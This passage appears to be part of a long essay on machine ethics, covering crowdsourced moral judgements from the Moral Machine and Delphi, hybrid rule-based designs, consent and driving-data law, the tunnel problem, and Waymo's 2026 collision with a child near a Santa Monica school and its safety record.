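Nobody knows these percentages. A doctor can check a thermometer against laboratory tests, but there is no agreed list of wrong acts to check the public's judgments against. Kim and colleagues raise this problem about an earlier program by Susan and Michael Anderson that learned from professional ethicists. To know whether ethicists are usually right, we would first have to identify the right principles some other way, and then we could use those principles instead. Ethicists also disagree with each other, and research suggests that their intuitions are not very different from other people's.

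A defender can reply that we also use people's judgements to test moral principles. The natural way to test a principle is to see whether it gives acceptable answers in particular cases, and someone has to judge what is acceptable. If judgements were no evidence at all, it would be hard to reject any principle, however monstrous, so some trust in them is unavoidable. This seems right, but it only supports trusting judgements that people still hold after comparing them with principles and with other cases. Very few of the answers in a large survey meet that standard.

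### What dilemmas can test

Some researchers treat survey answers as correct without asking whether they are evidence of what a machine ought to do. They give a program a set of dilemmas and measure how often it picks what most people picked. LaCroix objects that this score measures agreement with the respondents, not how ethical the program is. A carmaker could still advertise a high score as proof that its car was the ethical one.

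Philosophers designed dilemmas to study people's intuitions, not to show what a machine ought to do. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in a 1967 article about abortion, partly because readers have fewer settled opinions about trolleys. Philosophers change the details of a dilemma until people's intuitions change, as they do between the lever and footbridge cases, and then look for an explanation. LaCroix thinks this method shows only what explains those intuitions if people have them. Dilemmas are designed to have no right answer, so they can't test whether a machine chooses correctly.

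Someone who thinks there are no moral facts might reply that public acceptance is the closest thing to ethics anyone could measure. LaCroix accepts this but considers it irrelevant, because many researchers present their results as if they had measured ethics itself. LaCroix and Luccioni add that any test of how ethical a machine is assumes that moral facts exist, which philosophers dispute. They suggest measuring agreement with values instead, because people would then naturally ask whose values they are.

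LaCroix is right that a program that matches the Moral Machine's players 95 per cent of the time should be advertised in exactly those words. But the claim that there is "no right answer" is too strong for some of the questions. Whether to hit a person or a cat is not much of a dilemma, and both the public and the German commission favoured sparing the person.

If a question has no right answer, the argument also helps those who favor a vote, because the vote can't get it wrong. The people who have to live with the result may still have a claim to choose it, but that claim rests on fairness, not on the idea that the public knows best.

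### Quick answers and shared prejudices

The third premise is about people's considered choices, but Etienne argues that visitors to the Moral Machine gave their choices little thought. In Rigley's summary, they gave their first response without reasoning about what was right, and adding up uninformed beliefs doesn't produce reasoned knowledge. Outside surveys, people facing moral questions argue with each other and sometimes change their minds.

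People's choices also depend on the setting. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved dilemmas differently when they read them than when they had to act in virtual reality. At least one of the two sets of answers is a poor guide to what people would choose on reflection, and we can't tell which from the experiment.

Defenders often answer that individual mistakes cancel out in a large crowd. The classic example is a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues discuss this example and call it a category error to treat morality the same way, because the answer to a moral question can't be measured as an ox's weight can.

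Even if there are moral facts, pooling people's choices can't cancel a prejudice that most of them share. Talat and colleagues give the example of hostility to Roma people, which is the majority view in some parts of Europe. Surveying more people there would only measure the hostility more precisely.

### The homeless pedestrian

Noothigattu and colleagues built a voting system from Moral Machine data. In 2017, for The Outline's *What would the average human do?*, a journalist asked one of the system's designers, the computer scientist Ariel Procaccia, whom it would kill in various situations. It would kill one person rather than two, a criminal rather than someone who wasn't a criminal, and a homeless person rather than someone with a home.

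Procaccia replied that the system was a proof of concept and not ready for use. He defended the idea behind it, saying that people sometimes make decisions others disagree with, but "overall democracy works".

Each of the four claims in the third premise is poorly supported here. The players' answers are weak evidence because their bias on social status disappeared when they could answer with sliders. Pooling the answers didn't cancel the bias because the players were mostly biased in the same direction.

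The system also made the bias stronger. If people save a person with a home over a homeless person in 55 out of 100 dilemmas where all else is equal, a car that always takes the higher-scoring option will save the person with a home in all 100. This turns the public's slight and perhaps unconscious bias into a fixed rule against homeless people.

It is also doubtful that the public whose choices produced the rule would accept it, since they might be appalled to learn of it. Few people think that a majority is entitled to decide that a homeless person's life counts for less. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told The Outline that learning from a crowd makes a machine "ethical or unethical in the same way that large numbers of people are".

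Procaccia could fairly say that one bad answer doesn't discredit the method, since every method gives some. But the premise was that people's choices are the best guide *available*, and in this case tossing a coin would have been better. It would give both people an equal chance, and it needs no data or moral theory.

Deleting social status from the list of features would fix this particular problem, but someone would have to decide to do that and would find no reason for it in the data.

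### When morals change

Survey data also reflects the views of the time when it was collected. John Stuart Mill, whom Talat and colleagues quote, noticed that a belief held by nearly everyone in one age can look absurd to the next. A program trained on public opinion in the early nineteenth century might have defended slavery, and one trained in the mid-twentieth century might have condemned gay people.

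Retraining the program every year is a partial solution, because it helps only after the majority has changed its mind. The abolitionists were right before most people agreed with them, and until then a machine that followed the average view would have given the wrong answer about slavery. If people also took moral guidance from such machines, the machines could slow changes in moral opinion. Talat and colleagues argue that a society's ethics develops through disagreement, so people need to be able to see a machine's norms and challenge them.

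Laws go out of date too, and legislatures have been slow to repeal bad ones. But a law is written down, and there is a known procedure for changing it. Someone who objects to one of a million averaged judgements inside a program has no obvious place to complain.

### Acceptance and entitlement

The remaining two claims don't depend on the public being right. The first is practical. If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, and people reject cars that offend their moral views, then offending those views leads to more deaths. Awad and colleagues say that consulting the public about hard cases would make people more willing to accept the technology, though they didn't test this.

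Iyad Rahwan, one of the Moral Machine's creators, had found that most people approve of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save others, but would rather not ride in one. They might therefore be less willing to buy a car that followed their stated views. Carmakers mostly care whether their customers accept a car, but pedestrians are exposed to it whether or not they accept it.

In *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist, the Moral Machine's researchers make a wider case for asking the public. Experts are supposed to serve the public interest, which is hard to do without knowing what the public wants. But opinion polls seldom uncover people's reasons, and official comment periods mostly attract those who already follow the issue and can read technical regulations. Where experts are divided, as the German commission was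 over whether numbers should count, public opinion could break the tie. If experts overrule the public, knowing its view at least lets them prepare an explanation.

This is a good reason to ask people what they think, and the researchers are careful not to claim more. A policymaker can learn from a survey that most people want to save children first and still conclude that the car shouldn't consider age. On this argument, public opinion should be part of the discussion, but it doesn't settle what the car ought to do.

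Procaccia does claim that authority when he appeals to democracy. People in a democracy are entitled to make some decisions together even when they may decide badly, and how a dangerous machine behaves on public roads seems to be one of them. Talat and colleagues object that a model built from collected judgements is "populism without democracy". It is based on majority opinion, but nobody campaigned, debated or voted, and nobody can vote it out. The visitors to an online game didn't know they were helping to set rules. If the public is entitled to decide, the authority of its decision seems to come from a fair procedure rather than from a dataset, however large.

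### Delphi

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released to the public in October 2021, is an ambitious attempt to teach a machine everyday morality from people's judgements. A user types in a situation and Delphi returns a moral verdict. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) give examples in which Delphi's verdict is that killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong.

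Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements that the researchers assembled from existing datasets:

| Source | Contents | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Everyday situations | 1.5 million |
| Moral Stories | Short stories with moral and immoral actions | 144,000 |
| Social Bias Frames | Statements about social groups | 28,000 |
| ETHICS | Clear-cut moral situations | 21,000 |

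Most of the judges were educated, white American crowdworkers. Many of the situations came from Reddit, including a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong.

On new examples from the Norm Bank, Delphi's answers matched the crowdworkers' 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 79.5 per cent for GPT-4 and 60.2 per cent for GPT-3. The comparison favours Delphi, because it was trained on a huge number of examples from the same source and the other two models were given none. With 30 examples in its prompt, GPT-3 rose to 82.8 per cent, so part of the gap was probably due to unfamiliarity with how the crowdworkers judged things. Models have also improved a great deal since.

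The score measures how well Delphi predicts its judges, which is the distinction LaCroix insists on. It also doesn't show how far the judges agreed. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021), an early response to the project, notes that three workers checked each answer and the majority decided. An answer that one of the three rejected therefore counts the same as one that all three accepted.

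Visitors to the website soon found worse problems. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that users could fairly easily get Delphi to produce racist, sexist or pro-genocidal verdicts. Within days the institute added a disclaimer, and soon afterwards it added three boxes that users had to tick before using Delphi. The episode is weak evidence against the claim about acceptance, because a machine built to reflect people's views upset many people. But some of those verdicts were probably errors that few crowdworkers would have endorsed.

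Delphi was also unreliable on the law. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes Delphi's developers as saying that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light, so they were correcting the model with a principle they already held.

### The critics and the reply

Talat and colleagues think better data wouldn't fix the project. In their view, a program that gives moral verdicts is prescribing, whatever its makers intended. Delphi's developers called it a descriptive model, one that reports what people think, but its answer to a question about killing a bear is "it's wrong", not "most of our crowdworkers would call this wrong".

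They also find the goal confused. A good description of society should include varied and conflicting opinions, but a guide to action can't include instructions both to do something and not to do it. Some of Delphi's judgements also aren't moral ones. Its verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "it's bad", which is sound medical advice but has little to do with ethics.

Their last complaint is about responsibility. A crowdworker can answer for their own judgement. But once a program has combined it with a million others to judge a new case, no particular person holds the resulting view, and the workers have no control over how anyone uses it.

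Jiang and colleagues answer much of this criticism in their 2025 paper, though they don't name these critics in their main argument. They describe Delphi as a predictor of Americans' moral judgements, which they say they don't necessarily endorse. Talat and colleagues had complained that nearly all the original authors were computer scientists, and the team now includes a philosopher, Regina Rini.

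Jiang and colleagues defend Delphi mainly by appealing to John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers could discover the principles behind people's moral sense by collecting people's judgements on many cases and looking for patterns. Rawls later added that theory has to "work from both ends". Sometimes we revise a principle because it gives an unacceptable answer, and sometimes we give up a popular judgement because it conflicts with justice. Philosophers call this process reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi supplies only the collected judgements, and that it also needs principles of justice because a crowd can share prejudices.

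They measured those prejudices by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people, which made 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 per cent of the statements, or about 105. It rejected 6.07 per cent of those about groups defined by wealth or class, and homeless people were among the groups whose rights it rejected most often. The Moral Machine system and Delphi had different designers, data and methods, but both put homeless people at a disadvantage, as one would expect if the prejudice came from the public and not from the software.

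When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the failures fell to 0.2 per cent. They take this as a sign that Delphi had also learned people's hopes for a fairer world. Some of the original failures may therefore have described how homeless people are actually treated, although Delphi presented them as moral verdicts.

The reply makes a large concession, because if the crowd's judgements need correcting by principles of justice, the crowd is not the final authority. It also doesn't fully answer the point about prescription, because the researchers recommend practical uses, such as steering a story-writing program towards more moral sentences. Delphi only describes people's judgements while it stays in a laboratory, but a program that uses it to choose between sentences is acting on its verdicts. The developers could have Delphi report what share of people would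 agree with each verdict, which would make users less likely to mistake a summary of opinion for a ruling.

### Principles with room for opinion

Both camps have ended up proposing hybrids, though they divide the work differently.

Kim and colleagues let principles set the test and use observation only for facts. One of their principles is that your reasons for an action must still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acts the same way. If *C* stands for the reasons and *A* for the action, agent *a* may act only if

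◇ₐ P(∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a)).

In words, *a* can rationally believe (◇ₐ) that it is physically possible (P) for everyone with these reasons to act on them while *a*'s own reasons still hold and *a* still acts. For example, an ambulance might use its siren on every trip, emergency or not, because the siren gets it there sooner. If all ambulances did this, drivers might start to ignore sirens. The siren would then no longer save time, and the plan would fail the test. Whether drivers would ignore sirens is a question of fact that a survey can help answer.

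People's conduct matters in the same way. In some places drivers push into a main road without waiting for a gap, and other drivers expect it and make room. In other places the same move causes crashes. A self-driving car has to account for the local habit to predict what will happen, but the habit doesn't justify anything by itself. On this view, a delivery robot's makers can use footage of commuters pushing past each other to predict whether people will step aside, but not to settle whether the robot may push.

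This division is clear, but the principles need defending too. Another of them forbids actions incompatible with other people's legitimate plans, unless those people consent. Kim and colleagues apply it to a driver who sees a pedestrian dash into the road while another car follows close behind. Braking might cause a crash, but not braking is certain to kill or badly injure the pedestrian. They conclude that the driver must brake, because the car behind might stop in time, "even if this improbable". Taken literally, the rule requires braking even when it will very probably kill someone in the car behind. Many people would reject that, which seems a good reason to reexamine the rule.

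The other kind of hybrid uses principles to set limits and lets the public decide within them. In the method of Awad and colleagues, experts choose which features of a situation may count, the public judges cases that combine them, and a program searches for a readable rule that fits the majority's verdicts. For the care robot, Awad and colleagues imagine the program producing a rule that the robot should tell the doctor if accepting the patient's refusal would cause any harm or deprive the patient of a substantial benefit.

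They tried the method on 16 dilemmas from the Moral Machine, with about 15,500 responses. Each dilemma set people crossing legally against people crossing illegally, with one person on one side and two on the other, and one side male and the other female. Half involved children. The majority chose to save the legal crossers in all 16 dilemmas, including the eight in which they were outnumbered, and the method produced the policy "spare the legal".

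Anyone can read that policy and argue with it, a large advantage over Delphi. The policy also shows how much depends on the experts' part of the job. In the full Moral Machine data, the number of lives mattered more than legality. Here legality took priority every time, perhaps because no group had more than two people. A car that applied the short version of the policy to one legal pedestrian and ten jaywalkers would kill the ten, but nobody had asked the public about such a case. The researchers accept that the choice of features is debatable and often biased, and suggest that citizens help make it.

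Jiang and colleagues tried two hybrids of their own. For Delphi+, they collected questions that Delphi had answered wrongly on its public website, many of them about social justice, and paid crowdworkers to judge them. Failures on the human rights test fell from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. Crowdworkers still made the judgements, but the researchers chose the questions according to their own sense of justice.

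DelphiHYBRID adds ten written moral rules, such as "do not kill", to Delphi. Given a phrase like "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good", it splits the phrase into parts, judges each part using both Delphi and the rules, and searches for the final verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. A person can inspect the steps. The program weighs the rules along with the crowd's judgements, so they are not absolute limits.

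None of these designs would satisfy everyone. Kim and colleagues object to using principles only to limit what a machine may learn. If the machine learns norms within those limits, they argue, it is still deriving "ought" from "is". A defender can reply that if we accept the principle that people should settle by a fair vote whatever morality leaves open, the argument includes a moral premise and commits no fallacy. Kim and colleagues could still ask for a defence of that principle, and Talat and colleagues would question whether people had actually voted.

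Etienne would keep the machine out of the decision regardless of the rule it followed. LaCroix could accept a hybrid as long as nobody used its score to certify it as ethical.

Defenders of public opinion complain in turn that experts draw the limits. Procaccia might ask what gave a German commission the right to overrule millions of Moral Machine users on age. A critic could answer that a pensioner's claim to equal protection shouldn't depend on the result of a survey.

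## Consent: whose it is, and to what

A pensioner who learns how a driverless car would treat her in a crash might object that the rule is unfair. She might also object that nobody asked her, and that objection would be valid even if the rule is good. Similarly, a surgeon who removes a patient's appendix without permission has wronged the patient, even if the operation goes well.

Doctors have not always thought so. Until the later twentieth century many of them made decisions on their patients' behalf, and some lied to patients as a matter of principle. The modern standard is informed consent, which requires all of the following:

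- The person is able to understand the decision.
- Somebody has explained what it involves, including the risks.
- Nobody is putting undue pressure on them.
- They have real alternatives.
- They can change their mind later.

A further condition of consent is that people can only give up claims of their own. A man cannot lend out his neighbour's bicycle, for example. This condition hardly comes up in surgery, because the patient is the one being operated on, but it causes most of the trouble with machines that share a street with everyone.

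### Choices that become data

Suppose a car owner ticks a box that lets the maker train its software on video from the car. He is an adult, nobody forced him, and the car will still run if he says no. But he can't know what the software will learn from his video, since that depends on millions of other clips. His right to withdraw consent is also weak, because the maker can delete his video but can't easily remove its influence from a trained network. It would have to retrain the network without his video, which is a lot of work for one customer.

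The people who wrote the text used to train language models had even less information about how it would be used. Many of them posted it before such models existed, when nobody could have explained the use to them. The people whose forum quarrels helped to train Delphi clearly agreed to let strangers judge them, but it is much less clear that they agreed to help a machine judge other people. In the European Union, companies may mine work they can lawfully access unless the copyright owner has reserved it from commercial data mining. An author who has never heard of this rule hasn't consented to mining by failing to reserve their work.

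Visitors to the Moral Machine came closer to meeting most of the conditions. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* describes them as volunteers playing a game version of the dilemma, and they could close the page whenever they liked. It is less certain what they agreed to. According to BusinessGhana's *If forced to choose, who should a self-driving car kill*, the researchers wanted a "global conversation" in which people would tell their preferences to the companies that design moral algorithms and the policymakers who regulate them. A visitor who knew this could expect a carmaker to read the findings. Noothigattu and colleagues went further and used the answers to build a rule for choosing who dies.

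There are reasons to treat the original consent as good enough. Several researchers worked on both projects, the second was also research, and no car on the road used the result. Asking more than a million people again would have been impossible if they had left no address.

But taking part in a study is different from voting, because voters ought to know that they are voting. Someone playing a game may click on an answer out of curiosity, which does no harm if the aim is to find out how people respond to dilemmas. One way to test whether consent covers a new use is to ask whether people would have wanted to answer differently had they known about it. For social status, the players' slider settings suggest that they would, so a rule built from their answers to the dilemmas goes beyond what many of them would have agreed to.

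Medical researchers have a partial solution. Biobanks, which store blood and tissue for studies not yet planned, often ask donors for broad consent and have a committee check each later use. A website like the Moral Machine could do the same and tell visitors that their answers might one day influence how a machine behaves. That would be fairer to visitors but would not help the people the machine encounters.

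### Why privacy isn't permission

Engineers sometimes treat consent as a privacy problem. In *Privacy-preserving Crowd-guided AI Decision-making in Ethical Dilemmas*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) worry that someone could work backwards from Noothigattu and colleagues' finished rule to an individual's moral views. The worry is plausible, since attackers have recovered a recognisable face from a trained face-recognition program.

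Their remedy is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single person's data can make much difference to the result. Let *D* be everyone's answers and *D′* the same answers with one voter's changed in any way at all. For any set *S* of possible results, the procedure *Y* must satisfy

P(Y(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(Y(D′) in S).

A smaller *ε* means stronger protection. With *ε* = 0.1, the multiplier is about 1.105. If the published rule has a 10 per cent chance of falling in some range given a voter's real answers, that chance would stay between about 9 and 11 per cent whatever the voter had answered. So someone who sees the rule can learn almost nothing about the voter.

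To achieve this, Wang and colleagues first cap each voter's weights, so that their sizes add up to at most *B*. Changing one voter among *N* can then shift the average by at most 2*B*/*N* in total, and they add noise to each weight with an average size of

2B / (Nε).

With *B* = 10, *ε* = 0.1 and Noothigattu and colleagues' 1.3 million voters, the noise is about 0.00015, too small to matter. With 100 voters it would be 2, enough to obscure most of the weights. Voters who don't trust the researchers can add the noise to their own weights before submitting them, but with 1.3 million voters, this makes the average about 1,100 times noisier.

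This works well against leaks, but it doesn't provide consent. It guarantees that the rule comes out almost the same whatever any one person answered. A player who is horrified to have helped build a rule against homeless people gains nothing from knowing that nobody can discover how they voted, and changing their answers would not noticeably affect the rule.

The technique also does not protect people who refused to take part. Suppose thousands of young men let an insurer record their driving, and the insurer learns that young men brake late. A young man who refused will pay a higher premium too, because others consented, even though his own data stayed private.

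The same thing happens with driving video. An owner who shares clips also shares pictures of cyclists and pedestrians, and the software will apply what it learns to cyclists everywhere. Even if a million owners agree, the company has no consent from cyclists.

### The law on driving data

Consent matters less in law than many drivers probably assume. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, video that shows an identifiable person is personal data, and a company needs a legal ground to use it. Consent is one of six, and it must be specific, informed, and as easy to withdraw as to give. A company that films streets can't ask everyone who walks past, so it is more likely to rely on "legitimate interests", a ground that applies when its need for the data outweighs the interests of the people filmed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing into the regulation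 that developing AI can count as such an interest.

The regulation also generally bars a company that gathers data for one purpose from using it for an incompatible one, but it treats scientific research as compatible if there are safeguards. Using survey answers to build a decision rule for research would therefore be easier to defend than putting that rule in a car.

Since September 2025 the EU's Data Act has also required carmakers to have a contract with a car's user before they use non-personal data that the car generates. A user is someone who owns, rents or leases the car, so the Act doesn't require a contract with a cyclist beside it.

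The United States has no general federal privacy law. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in a car's crash recorder belongs to the car's owner or lessee, but the official definition of that data excludes audio and video, which a company needs to imitate drivers. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with General Motors, which it accused of collecting and selling drivers' locations and driving habits without proper consent. The case concerned the sale of records to others, such as the agencies that supply insurers, not their use in training software.

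China's rules on car data, in force since October 2021, cover people outside the car. If a company can't get their consent and needs to send video of them elsewhere, it must first make them anonymous, for instance by blurring their faces. This is a sensible protection against exposure, but a car can still learn from the blurred video to pass too close to cyclists.

### The tunnel and the defibrillator

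The user of a machine seems a better candidate for consent, since they at least chose to use it. In *An ethical dilemma* (Robohub, 2014), the philosopher Jason Millar described what is now known as the tunnel problem. You are alone in a driverless car on a single-lane mountain road, approaching a narrow tunnel. A child tries to run across the road and trips, blocking the entrance. The car can carry on and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill you.

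Much of the earlier debate was about what a car should do in such a case. Millar was more interested in who should decide, and thought it shouldn't be the car's designers. This is an end-of-life decision for the person in the car, and in medicine such decisions generally belong to the patient. Someone with cancer may refuse chemotherapy, and a dying patient may refuse resuscitation. A designer who fixes the answer in advance treats an intensely personal question as though it had one correct answer for everybody, which Millar calls paternalism by design.

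A year later, Millar (2015) developed the comparison into a theory about devices in *Technology as Moral Proxy*. Millar argues that some devices answer moral questions through their settings, contrary to the widely held view that objects are morally neutral and only their designers and users are open to moral criticism. Millar calls such a device a moral proxy. The term comes from medicine, where a proxy, often a relative, makes decisions for a patient who can't. An ideal human proxy conveys only what the patient would have wanted.

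Millar gives the example of Jane, a fictional patient with a dangerous heart condition and a defibrillator implanted in her chest. The device shocks her heart if the rhythm becomes life-threatening. After three quiet years, it gives her seven series of shocks during a meeting at work, each one like a kick from a horse. Her doctors tell her that it performed perfectly. Whether the device is on or off determines whether it will try to resuscitate Jane. If she wants no more shocks but can't get anyone to switch it off, it is acting as somebody else's proxy.

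Real patients run into this problem. *Who Controls the Medical Technology Placed in Our Bodies?* (2025) describes a hospice patient who wanted his defibrillator turned off so that it wouldn't prolong his dying, and the ethics consultants supported him. Pullman and Hodgkinson, in *The Curious Case of the De-ICD*, report a harder case, in which a competent patient wanted his device taken out although it had reportedly saved his life at least twice. His doctors warned that without it he would almost certainly have a potentially lethal cardiac event within two years. The consultation took more than eight months.

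On Millar's view, leaving the passenger out of the decision is paternalistic even if the car happens to do what the passenger would have chosen. This is consistent with the case of the surgeon and the appendix, where a good result doesn't make up for not asking.

Millar also accepts that the view has practical limits. A car that asked about every possible crash would be unusable, and a nurse doesn't need a signed form to take someone's temperature. Designers should therefore ask only about serious choices, and should avoid hiding those choices in a default the user never sees. Other writers have since developed the idea into an adjustable ethics setting.

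### What the readers said

Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014) put the tunnel problem to the site's readers. Of the 113 respondents, 64 per cent said the car should continue straight and kill the child, and 36 per cent said it should swerve. Nearly half found the question easy, in about equal proportions on both sides.

Asked who should decide, 44 per cent of respondents chose the passenger, 33 per cent lawmakers and 12 per cent the manufacturer or designer. Passengers led lawmakers by only about 12 people. The respondents were readers of a robotics website, and 93 of them were men, so the poll is weak evidence of public opinion. Their reasons, set out in Robohub's *My (autonomous) car, my safety* (2014), are more useful than the totals.

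| Who should decide | Main reasons given |
|---|---|
| Passenger | Freedom to make life-and-death decisions (55%); most affected (12%); ownership (10%) |
| Lawmakers | Fair and impartial (30%); democratically legitimate (27%); the same rules for every car (27%) |
| Manufacturer or designer | Technical expertise (63%); distrust of lawmakers (13%) |

One participant wrote, "I bought the car. It should protect me." Among those who wanted the car to swerve, 11 per cent thought that passengers enter an implicit "risk contract" by getting in. Buying or boarding a car could count as consent to some risk, but only if the buyer or passenger knew how the car would behave and could have chosen one that behaved differently.

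The child is affected just as much as the passenger. But the poll asked everyone to imagine being the passenger, which makes it natural to say that the passenger is the most affected.

### Consenting for somebody else

A reader of *The Tunnel Problem*, a post by the philosopher Roger Crisp for the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, explained what is wrong with the medical comparison. A patient who refuses chemotherapy is deciding only about their own life. The tunnel case is more like doctors letting one of two patients who need the same organ choose who gets it. Most people would pick themselves, and nobody would call that informed consent.

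Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, makes the same point more generally. Imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was theirs to make. Millar assumes that the choice in the tunnel case belongs to the passenger because the passenger's life is at stake. But the child's life is at stake too, so by that test the choice is also the child's, and neither can claim it alone.

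The limits Millar places on passengers' choices suggest that the decision isn't purely personal. According to Crisp, Millar thinks it would be absurd to let someone choose a car that swerves only for males. Crisp asks why people's moral commitments should count only within a certain range. The obvious reply is that a sexist setting would wrong a girl in the road, but that means her claims limit what the passenger may choose.

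Crisp would rather say that there is a right answer and we don't know what it is. Some people think driving on is unjust killing, and others think the driver may refuse to sacrifice herself. Hardly anyone thinks it is wrong for her to swerve and save the child. A driver who wants to be sure she does no wrong should therefore swerve, and other things being equal, a car should swerve for her.

The last step of the argument is weak because we admire someone who dies to save a child partly for choosing to do so. As another reader commented, few people would approve of forcing that sacrifice on someone. A car that swerves to save a child without its passenger's consent kills someone who didn't choose to die and who might also be a child.

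So the objection to Millar succeeds, but it doesn't follow that the decision should go back to the designers. They have no more authority over the child's life than the passenger has and, unlike the passenger, they aren't in danger.

### The child outside the school

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody at the wheel hit a nine-year-old girl on her way into Grant Elementary School in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. According to preliminary findings by federal investigators, reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), she got out of the last of five cars queuing at a junction and ran into the road between that car and the one in front. The robotaxi was coming the other way at 17 miles an hour, and it braked but hit her. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries, and a Waymo worker in Michigan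 called the emergency services.

Waymo said that its car had slowed to under 6 miles an hour before it hit the child. By the company's own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). If that is right, the human driver's collision would have had more than five times as much energy, because energy grows with the square of the speed.

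However, the model compares how well a person and the software would have braked from the same speed. It doesn't show that 17 miles an hour was the right speed outside a school, with other children about, a crossing guard on duty and cars double-parked. Under steady braking over a fixed distance, the square of the speed falls by a fixed amount, in this case by at least

17² − 6² = 253.

The square root of 253 is about 15.9, so on this rough calculation, a car travelling at 15 miles an hour that began to brake at the same point would have stopped before it reached her. A passenger would hardly have noticed the difference in speed. The federal road-safety regulator is examining how the cars are meant to behave around schools at these times, including whether they keep to the speed limit.

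Choosing that speed means weighing a few seconds of a passenger's time against a small risk to children. The passenger agreed to the ride and the company chose the speed, but nobody asked the children or their parents.

### Did she agree by being there?

One possible reply is that everyone who uses a road tacitly consents to the traffic on it. John Locke thought that even someone "barely travelling freely on the highway" had tacitly consented to the country's government. David Hume objected that a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

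Silence can amount to consent when a chairman asks for objections and nobody speaks, because everyone in the room knows what silence will mean and could easily object. A nine-year-old who crosses a road to get to school is in a different position. The law requires her to get an education, she has to cross the road to do it, and she is too young to consent to much.

Some of those affected have spoken up. In *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, written for Education Week, Blad (2026) reports that school districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while pupils were arriving or leaving. Austin had documented 23 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. The violations continued after a December 2025 recall meant to stop them, and the district repeated its request in January.

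In one of the Austin cases, the car stopped for the bus, and its software prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no. Five other vehicles, driven by people, also passed the bus. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the regulator opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A company can dispute what these cases show about its software, but it can't plausibly say that the districts tacitly agreed.

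### Risks in both directions

Another defence does not depend on consent. Two drivers who pass on a narrow road endanger each other, and both gain from being able to drive. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that people may expose one another to risks of about the same size, and that someone who imposes a much larger risk than they receive should pay for the harm it causes.

This works well enough between drivers but badly between a car and a pedestrian. A nine-year-old who runs into a robotaxi is no danger to its passengers or the company's shareholders, and she can't restore the balance by riding in one herself. A Los Angeles Times columnist notes that minors can't have a Waymo account, apart from 14- to 17-year-olds in a trial in Phoenix, and aren't supposed to ride without an adult.

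She might still benefit indirectly if the robotaxi that hit her at 6 miles an hour had taken the place of a human driver who would have hit her at 14.

### Safer on average

The newest figures on this are strong. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and it compares its crashes with what average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities:

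| Crashes involving | Waymo's rate against human drivers' | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% lower | 55 |
| Any injury | 82% lower | 841 |
| An injured pedestrian | 93% lower | 87 |
| An injured cyclist | 86% lower | 56 |

Waymo made these calculations itself, although it publishes the data behind them. The figures for human drivers come from police reports, which miss many crashes. For the broader injury comparison, Waymo therefore adjusts them upward using a national estimate that may not fit each city. It also adjusts for its cars driving more in the riskier parts of town. The comparison leaves out motorways.

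The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found a smaller but still large advantage for Waymo. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles of the kind people usually report to the police, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower. Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, though the sample there was small. The researchers could make these comparisons only because Waymo volunteers its mileage, which other companies don't have to disclose.

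Robotaxis are safer for pedestrians too, so the overall safety gain doesn't come from shifting danger from passengers to pedestrians. They have 93 per cent fewer pedestrian injury crashes per mile, so they would have to drive more than 13 times as far as the cars they replaced before pedestrians were worse off. They may well add some traffic, for example by attracting people who would otherwise take the bus, but an increase that large is hard to imagine.

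Bystanders may still have grounds for complaint. Benefiting from something isn't the same as consenting to it, as the appendix showed, and the averages don't cover every group. The published figures aren't broken down by age and don't isolate the half hour before school, so they don't show whether a child at a school gate is 93 per cent safer or only 20 per cent safer.

They also compare robotaxis with the average human driver, when the company is often choosing between two versions of its own software. Late in 2025 Waymo announced that it was reprogramming its cars to be "more confidently assertive", and the Los Angeles Times columnist later rode in one as it nudged into rush-hour traffic. The change could have made the cars more dangerous to the people around them and still left them far safer than human drivers. A reader of Crisp's post imagined the opposite change, in which driving at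 80 per cent of the speed limit would prevent almost all the remaining collisions with pedestrians and cyclists but make every journey take 25 per cent longer. The cars' good safety record doesn't settle whether they should slow down.

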